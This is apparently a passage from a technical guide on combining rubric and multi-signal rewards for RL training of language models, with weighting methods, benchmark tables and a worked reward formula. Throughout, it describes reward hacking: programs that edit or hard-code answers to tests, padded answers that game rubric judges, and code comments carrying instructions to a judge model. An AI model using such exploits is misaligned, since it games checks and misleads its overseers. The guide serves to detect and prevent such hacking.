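A model soon learns to meet the easy criteria but continues to fail some of the hard ones. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled groups of answers to 1,300 prompts from two models that had had no rubric training. All the answers in a group met the same 17–26% of the criteria, and all failed another 20–33%. Together these criteria carried about half the total weight, and the highest-weighted criteria were no more likely than the rest to distinguish between the answers.

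The half of the weight on criteria whose scores no longer vary within a group does less harm than it seems to, because GRPO's normalisation gives the same advantages as if the developer had deleted those criteria. Changing the weights during training can therefore help only by changing the balance among the criteria that still vary.

Two methods from May 2026 adjust the weights of rubric criteria during training. POW3R, by Tyagi and colleagues, gives more weight to criteria on which the answers to a prompt differed most in earlier passes through the data. *Focal Reward*, by Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), multiplies each criterion's weight by about $(1-P)^2$, where $P$ is the average score on that criterion in the current group of answers, as a share of the maximum. Answers with higher rewards count more in that average.

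The table shows the resulting factors for four criteria that start with equal weights. In this example, POW3R moves the weights halfway towards its target, and all answers count equally in *Focal Reward*. The factors average 1 in both columns.

| Answers that meet the criterion | POW3R | *Focal Reward* |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 1.07 | 0.06 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| 1 of 8 | 1.07 | 2.97 |

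The methods differ most in how they treat hard criteria. *Focal Reward* concentrates on them, while POW3R gives more weight to criteria that about half the answers meet. POW3R also does the opposite of GDPO by adding weight to criteria that already have a larger effective weight because their scores vary more.

Both methods can weaken the penalty for a rare violation. If seven of eight answers avoid a dangerous dose, *Focal Reward* cuts that criterion to 6% of its original weight, even though the eighth answer still needs to be penalized. POW3R halves the weight of a criterion that every answer has been meeting, so the first dangerous answer is penalized less than the developer intended. A veto therefore has to be applied separately from the adaptive weights.

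In ordinary use, both methods seem to help. POW3R won 24 of 30 comparisons across several small models and two datasets, and matched fixed weights in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. Tyagi and colleagues also report that rewards within a group spread 25–37% more widely, but GRPO divides by that spread, so the wider spread can't explain much of the gain.

Huang and colleagues compared *Focal Reward* with fixed weights and two stricter rules. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. For fixed weights and *Focal Reward*, it shows the better of two versions.

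| Reward | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto by hard rules | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Fixed weights | 43.5 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| *Focal Reward* | 45.7 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The veto lowered scores by 3 to 5 points compared with fixed weights. These benchmarks mostly measure general quality, so they capture this drop but little of what a veto prevents.

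### Weights that depend on the judge

A judge can be more decisive about some criteria than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges that score an answer on each criterion by how much more probable "yes" is than "no". The paper defines a criterion's *gain* as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. If one criterion has a gain of 20 and another 5, the first counts four times as much in an equally weighted sum.

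When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. A small gain often means that the judge can hardly tell good answers from bad ones on that criterion, and dividing by it enlarges the noise. Reducing each score to yes or no was far worse, at 31.4%, because it left many answers tied. Fan and colleagues propose clipping each score to the range between the group's typical low and high scores, which stops any criterion from dominating but still counts the judge's confidence within that range. This ranked answers best among the methods they compared.

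*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to criteria whose ratings look unreliable. It measures unreliability by the entropy of the ratings, $H = -\sum p \log p$, where $p$ is the share of answers that get each rating. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating, and highest if all ratings are equally common. The weight is proportional to $e^{-H/2}$, which is 0.45 for a criterion that uses five ratings equally often and 0.85 for one that gives 90% of answers one rating and 10% another.

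This weighting is based on a pattern across ten safety rules, where rules with higher entropy less often picked the answer that people preferred. The correlations ranged from −0.84 to −0.96 on three datasets. But low entropy doesn't make a criterion informative. If every answer scores 5 on a criterion, its entropy is zero and it gets the largest weight, although it can't separate good answers from bad ones. A criterion that separates them perfectly, with a 5 for every good answer and a 1 for every bad one, loses weight. POW3R would make the opposite adjustment in both cases. Li and colleagues found that their combined score was better than equal weights at identifying the better answer on safety questions. They didn't train a model on it, so it's unknown how well the weights work once a model starts to exploit them.

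### One rating for the whole answer

Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the answer with the whole rubric and its labels, then give one rating from 1 to 10 instead of using a formula. This *implicit* aggregation did better overall than the explicit sum, which they describe as brittle. The rubric still helped. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the trained model scored 23.9% when the judge had rated answers without a rubric during training, 32.0% when it had one, and 35.9% when the rubric was based on a reference answer.

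*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the medical criteria fixed and changes how they are converted into a reward. The paper trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and scores it in two ways. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score on detailed criteria specific to each conversation. *Appropriateness* uses separate criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

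| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the summed rubric score led the model to write four times as much and bury the important advice. The reward encouraged this. In edits to the untrained model's answers, naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Changing the weights didn't help, and neither did shortening the answers.

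ProRubric, the method in the last row, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what happens next. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", and an answer that matches it gets no credit for that group.

In the paracetamol example, one group could contain the three criteria about the dose, and the other could contain the warning, the symptoms and the fluids. The short safe answer then scores 0.60 and the dangerous one 0.40, which is the right order. But grouping limits compensation only within a group, so the dangerous answer still scores higher than the answer without a dose, which completes neither group and gets 0.

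*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a finer-grained approach and records which criteria depend on others. For example, an answer might get credit for stating how often to repeat a dose only if the dose itself is safe. A person or a model has to work out these dependencies for every rubric.

The single rating did as well as ProRubric on medicine, but not on science questions. On science, it recovered at most 3.2 points of lost appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, possibly because the judge had too many demanding criteria to weigh at once. All the trained models in the table scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained one. A language model did the scoring, though judges from two companies ranked the methods almost identically.

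### Telling excellent answers apart

As a model improves, most of its answers meet most of the criteria, so the reward depends on what separates the best answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the sum in four ways to address this and other problems. It uses vetoes, saturating scores, interaction terms that let one criterion change the value of another, and a function that stretches the differences between high scores, which are otherwise close together.

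They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 examples, with a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics. Its average score on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing and emotional understanding, rose from 65.3 to 70.5. That gain reflects the whole system, including careful data selection and two stages of training, so it doesn't show that any one of the four adjustments helped.

The model quickly learned to exploit individual criteria, so the team collected answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted them into types and wrote a new rubric to veto answers of those types. The sudden jumps in reward that had ruined earlier runs then became less of a problem, and training could continue for longer.

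Stretching the top of the scale helps only if the rubric ranks the top answers correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why mistakes there matter most. As described earlier, training in theory multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the highest-scoring tenth of the original model's answers makes up 63% of what the trained model writes. The lowest-scoring tenth makes up less than 0.01%, so errors in ranking bad answers hardly matter.

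Their method improves the rubric before training starts:

1. A model writes a first rubric for the prompt.
2. The judge scores a pool of answers from other, stronger models.
3. The first model compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or sharpens criteria to capture how they differ.
4. The last two steps repeat with the new rubric.

The table shows results for an 8B model trained on medical questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from a stronger version of the same model.

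| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four excellent, varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so the win rate may partly reflect GPT-4.1's biases. HealthBench is a better check because doctors wrote its criteria, and training with the refined rubrics also gave higher scores there. Imitating a strong model's answers scored 0.300 on HealthBench, so training with the first rubric gained nothing over imitation on that benchmark.

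### Choosing between a formula and a rating

A judge that rates the whole answer can consider how criteria affect each other, which fixed weights can't express. For example, it can give no credit for a well-explained dosing schedule if the dose is wrong, or count two overlapping criteria once. The developer also doesn't have to make up weights. For medical answers, the evidence suggests that this rating works better than a plain sum of the criterion scores.

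An explicit sum makes it possible to see why an answer scored 0.79, and to recalculate every reward with new weights without asking the judge again. It can also be less noisy. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the judge's errors on the criteria are independent and equally large, their variance in the total shrinks by a factor of

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

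For the paracetamol rubric this is 5.5, so the standard deviation of the noise in the total is 43% of that in one criterion. Errors that the criteria share, such as a bias toward confident prose, don't average out.

Neither an overall rating nor a plain sum guarantees that one serious error will reduce the score to zero. A judge told that a dangerous dose is unacceptable may still give a detailed answer that recommends one a 7 out of 10. The developer can guarantee a zero by asking about the dose separately and overriding the rating if the dose is dangerous. The judge can still weigh the other criteria flexibly.

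The veto then depends on a single verdict, and averaging over criteria can't offset an error in it, so software should make that check where it can. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, ties each required action to a software check. If the check fails, the criterion fails whatever the judge decided, and the reward is zero. For the paracetamol question, a program could extract the recommended dose and compare it with the safe limit for the child's weight, while the judge rates the explanation.

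## Testing a combined reward before and during training

A reward formula can look sensible and still give its highest score to an attempt nobody wants, as the equally weighted reward did with the program that edited its tests. A developer can catch many such mistakes before training, for much less than the cost of a failed run:

1. Rank a few dozen attempts by hand and compare the order with the reward's.
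2. Work out which trades and gambles the reward makes worthwhile.
3. Score the cheapest attempt that does nothing.
4. Train briefly on each signal alone and read what the model writes.

### Ranking attempts by hand

GRPO only compares attempts at the same task, so the sample needs several attempts at each of several tasks. Six attempts at each of six tasks give 90 pairs to compare. Some attempts should come from the model, and the developer should write the others to be bad in particular ways, such as a program that prints a constant or one that is correct except for a single mistake. Verma recommends testing the reward code on good, bad and nearly right cases, because once training starts, a bug in the reward looks exactly like a failure to learn. Whoever ranks the attempts should finish before seeing any rewards.

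Suppose the developer ranks the six programs B, A, C, D, E, F from best to worst. The weighted sum that uses the developer's stated exchange rates agrees with this order on only 8 of the 15 pairs. Adding a veto on editing the tests raises that to 13. The remaining two disagreements are about C, which the sum puts above both B and A. The developer said one test was worth 200 ms or two readability points, but the ranking contradicts this. The ranking is probably the better guide, because choosing between two actual programs is often easier than naming a rate.

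*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* uses such choices to find the weights. The framework (2026) treats each preference as a condition that rules out some sets of weights. Preferring A to C, for example, requires

$$0.1\,w_{\text{tests}} > 0.775\,w_{\text{speed}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{read}}.$$

If speed and readability have equal weights, tests need more than 12.75 times the weight of either. When no positive weights satisfy all the conditions, as when A has to beat F, either the person's choices are inconsistent or the formula needs a different form.

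The share of matching pairs is a useful summary, but it counts a reversal between B and F the same as one between A and C, so the developer should look at the worst reversals individually. It also helps to mark which attempts the model should write more often and check that they get positive advantages, since a ranking doesn't show how far apart the rewards are. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which proposes a measure of agreement between a person's preferences and a reward, warns that the result is unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

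### Trades and gambles

The exchange rates between signals show which trades a reward favours, and a related calculation shows which risks it favours. Suppose the model could write program A, which is correct but slow, or try an equally readable version that runs in 20 ms but passes no tests if it goes wrong.

With equal weights, A earns 0.50, a successful fast version earns 0.82 and a failed one earns 0.48. Trying the fast version therefore earns more on average if it works more than 5% of the time. A developer who wouldn't accept 19 broken programs for one fast one can see from this calculation that the reward is faulty, without training anything.

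### An audit of published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied both kinds of test to published work. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a trip.

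They first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed a higher score, because the penalty for crashing was too small to cancel the reward for the progress it had made.

The second test asks how often a car can crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. If a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, the reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

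$$p\,R_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{crash}} = R_{\text{parked}}.$$

Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre on a 10 km trip, loses 100 for a crash and earns 0 while parked. A successful trip earns 10, and a crash after 5 km earns −95. Driving and parking therefore earn the same on average when there are 9.5 successful trips for every crash, or one crash per 100 km. For driving to score better than parking only when crashes are more than a million kilometres apart, the penalty must be a million.

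Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The crash rate for those drivers is a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Knox and colleagues argue that developers can use a severe penalty if they start from a model that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually until it reaches its proper value. This answers a possible defence of these rewards, that a severe penalty would teach a car that drives badly to stop driving at all. They also found that all eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training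 length used for tuning, and a final run often lasts longer. Each change to a reward is therefore a reason to repeat the checks.

The audit dates from 2021, and the rewards it examined are weak evidence about current driving systems. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes two more recent audits, both of tests for AI agents. Wang and colleagues found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and built exploits that passed tasks without solving them. Zhong and colleagues examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, found that 16% were exploitable, and strengthened the checks. Any reward that relies on tests like these inherits their flaws, however well the developer combines the signals.

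### Scoring an attempt that does nothing

Staying parked is the right choice for a car that would otherwise crash. In the programming task, however, doing nothing should earn no more than any honest attempt. To check this, the developer should run two programs on every task in the training set, an empty one and one that prints a constant. Any test that either program passes by accident gives reward for no work. The developer can fix this by leaving such tests out of the score, and can still require programs to pass them.

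The most important comparison is between an empty program and weak but honest attempts at the hardest tasks, because the empty program can score higher than them even if it scores lower than B.

### Training on each signal alone

The last check before the main run is to train on each signal alone, which shows what behavior it encourages when no other signal constrains it. Li and colleagues trained on each signal for 300 steps to choose a primary one. Training on brevity could end with nine-token answers, while training on correctness kept answers hundreds of tokens long. For the six-program task, training on speed alone would probably lead to programs like E, and training on tests alone might lead to programs like F.

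They also measured how far each run moved the model from its original behaviour. In the maths experiments, the runs trained on auxiliary signals moved it 2.8 to 23 times as far as the runs trained on correctness. The measurement has to use text from the trained model. When they used text from the original 4B model instead, training on brevity seemed to have changed the model less than training on correctness (0.15 against 0.68), because the original model almost never writes the shortcut.

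Reading a few dozen outputs from each run is at least as useful as the measurement. A clean result is only mildly reassuring, because some shortcuts take far more than 300 steps to appear.

### What to record during training

A total reward can rise for good or bad reasons, so the developer needs records that tell them apart:

- **Each signal separately.** Record its mean and its spread within groups, before any weighting.
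- **The pass rate of each gate.** A gate that nearly every attempt fails blocks all the signals behind it.
- **The share of no-signal groups.** Count groups where everything passes separately from groups where everything fails, because they need opposite remedies.
- **The effective weight of each signal.** A product has no fixed weights, so for that kind of reward, use each signal's correlation with the advantage.
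- **A held-out measure that is not part of the reward.** For programs, this could be hidden tests on new problems, plus occasional readability ratings by people.

Without the last of these, the search agent's training would have looked successful while its answers got worse.

Verma also recommends saving the full text of attempts, along with the score on each signal, any errors in reading the answer, and the version of the reward code. The developer can then rescore old attempts after changing the formula. If storage is limited, a sample of the training attempts is enough.

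Small evaluations can mislead. At an accuracy of about 50%, the 95% margin of error is 16 percentage points with 36 questions, 9.8 with 100 and 4.4 with 500. One version of Verma's search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. Comparing two reward formulas is harder because results also vary between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs with each formula, and detecting a 2-point difference takes nearly 100.

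People should also read some of the highest-scoring attempts. If 5% of them exploit the reward, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies automating part of this with a stronger checker, which examines only some of the attempts during GRPO training and corrects the rewards of any it catches exploiting the reward.

### From symptom to first change

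The table combines Verma's diagnoses with the failures described in earlier sections. The causes it lists are only likely, so it makes sense to read some attempts before changing anything.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while the held-out measure falls | An auxiliary signal is easier to earn than the task itself | Pay that signal only in proportion to correctness |
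| Reward is flat and most groups contain only failures | The tasks are too hard, or the check is all-or-nothing | Use easier tasks or add partial credit |
| Reward is flat and most groups contain only passes | The tasks or thresholds are too easy | Use harder tasks or a stricter threshold |
| Reward is flat, but most groups contain differences | Measured performance may be lagging behind learning | Wait, and keep checking the held-out measure |
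| A minor signal has the largest effective weight | Its scores vary more than the developer expected | Rescale it with a fixed reference spread |
| Nearly every attempt fails one gate | The gate is too strict, or its detector is faulty | Check the rejected attempts by hand |
| Detected violations suddenly disappear | The model has improved, or it has found a way round the detector | Check the highest-scoring attempts by hand |
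| Format is nearly perfect, but no answers are correct | Format earns reward by itself, or the software misreads the answers | Test the answer reader, then make format credit depend on correctness |
| Answers get longer without getting better | The training software gives long correct answers extra influence, or a judge favours length | Change how the software averages over tokens, or limit length |

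In Verma's runs, the reward lagged 50 to 100 steps behind the model's real ability, so ten steps without a rise in reward were weak evidence of a problem. Waiting is therefore sometimes the right response to a flat reward, though the delay may differ in other runs.

A model can lose nearly all variety in its output because of the learning rate or other training settings, rather than the reward formula. Verma tracks this with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and intervenes if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. That threshold comes from his own experiments and is only a starting point.

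### A final reward for the six programs

Let $T$ be the share of tests passed, $S$ the speed score and $Q$ the readability score. Speed is again $1 - t/400$, with a minimum of 0 for programs that take longer than 400 ms, and readability is $(\text{rating}-1)/4$. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -0.5 & \text{if the program edited the tests} \\[4pt] T^3 \times \dfrac{1 + 0.25\,S + 0.25\,Q}{1.5} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

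| Program | T | S | Q | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.83 | +1.06 |
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.91 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.70 | +0.81 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.06 | −0.51 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| F | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.50 | −1.65 |

The order matches the developer's ranking on all 15 pairs. This doesn't independently confirm the formula, because the ranking guided the choice of formula. A proper test needs new attempts at other tasks.

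Multiplying by the test score means that speed and readability add no reward on their own. A weighted sum with a veto could give the same ranking if tests had 13 times the weight of each of the other signals, but E would still get 0.13 for doing nothing. The formula works like the gate that Li and colleagues used for brevity, with $T^3$ in place of a pass/fail check.

**The cube** penalizes a failed test heavily but still gives some partial credit. Passing nine tests instead of ten multiplies the reward by 0.729. In a group containing only C, D and E, C gets an advantage of +1.41, so the model can still learn from a near miss.

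The weights of 0.25 let speed and readability together raise a correct program's reward by at most half. They also keep 100 ms equivalent to one readability point, as before, which is consistent with the ranking. Dividing by 1.5 sets the highest possible reward at 1. With these choices, attempting the 20 ms version of A is worthwhile only if it works more than 83% of the time.

**The floor of −0.5** puts detected tampering below every honest attempt. As *Audit Where Hacks Pay* notes, a caught violation that gets the lowest possible reward can't have a positive advantage in any group. A floor of 0 would be too high because the cube leaves weak honest attempts with almost no reward. A program that passes two tests in 300 ms with a readability rating of 3 earns 0.006, while undetected tampering like F's earns 0.95. With a floor of 0, tampering would earn more on average than that program if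 the detector missed 1% of cases, compared with about 35% for a floor of −0.5.

### Other reasonable rankings

C's rank depends on what the failed test checks and who will use the program. A team that plans to repair and maintain the code might prefer C to both correct programs. Changing the power of $T$ is enough to express that preference.

| Power of T | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
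| 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.37 | C, B, A, D |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.15 | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.06 | B, A, C, D |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.02 | B, A, C, D |

The fourth power guarantees that every program that passes all ten tests scores higher than any program that fails one. The cube doesn't quite, because a very fast and readable program that fails one test can score up to 0.73, while a correct program with the lowest speed and readability scores gets 0.67.

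These numbers apply only to tasks with ten tests. If a task had 100 tests and C failed one, the cube would reduce its reward by just 3%, and C would rank above B. A developer whose tasks have different numbers of tests could set the penalty for one failure directly, or require programs to pass the most important tests.

Someone writing teaching material might rank A above B, because A is easier to read and students won't notice 280 ms. That ranking requires a readability weight more than 2.8 times the speed weight.

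Ranking E above D could even be reasonable. In a payment system, a program that gives wrong results may do more harm than one that visibly does nothing. The developer could give wrong results a negative reward, but the model might then learn to exit immediately on hard tasks. If the model could instead earn a small reward for reporting that it can't solve the task, the user would at least see that choice.

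### What this reward could still pay for

A program could store the expected answers to the ten tests and look them up. If it runs in 5 ms and gets a readability rating of 5, it earns 0.998, more than any of the six programs. The rule against editing tests doesn't apply, because the test files are unchanged. Hidden tests with freshly generated inputs would catch most such programs.

The formula can also reward fast programs that fail tests. If eight programs pass the same four tests and are equally readable, their rewards differ only because of speed. The cube shrinks these differences, but GRPO's normalisation scales them back up, so a program that is faster than seven equally slow ones gets an advantage of +2.65. The developer can prevent this by rewarding speed and readability only when all tests pass, or reduce it by setting a minimum for the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

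A judge model scores readability, and the program's comments might influence it. Comments that praise the code or contain instructions to the judge could raise a correct program's reward by as much as 0.17. Removing comments before judging would prevent much of this but would also discard useful ones, so occasional ratings by people are a better safeguard.

The reward doesn't penalize anything the formula leaves out. A program could run faster by using ten times as much memory or skipping a security check that no test covers, and its reward would go up.
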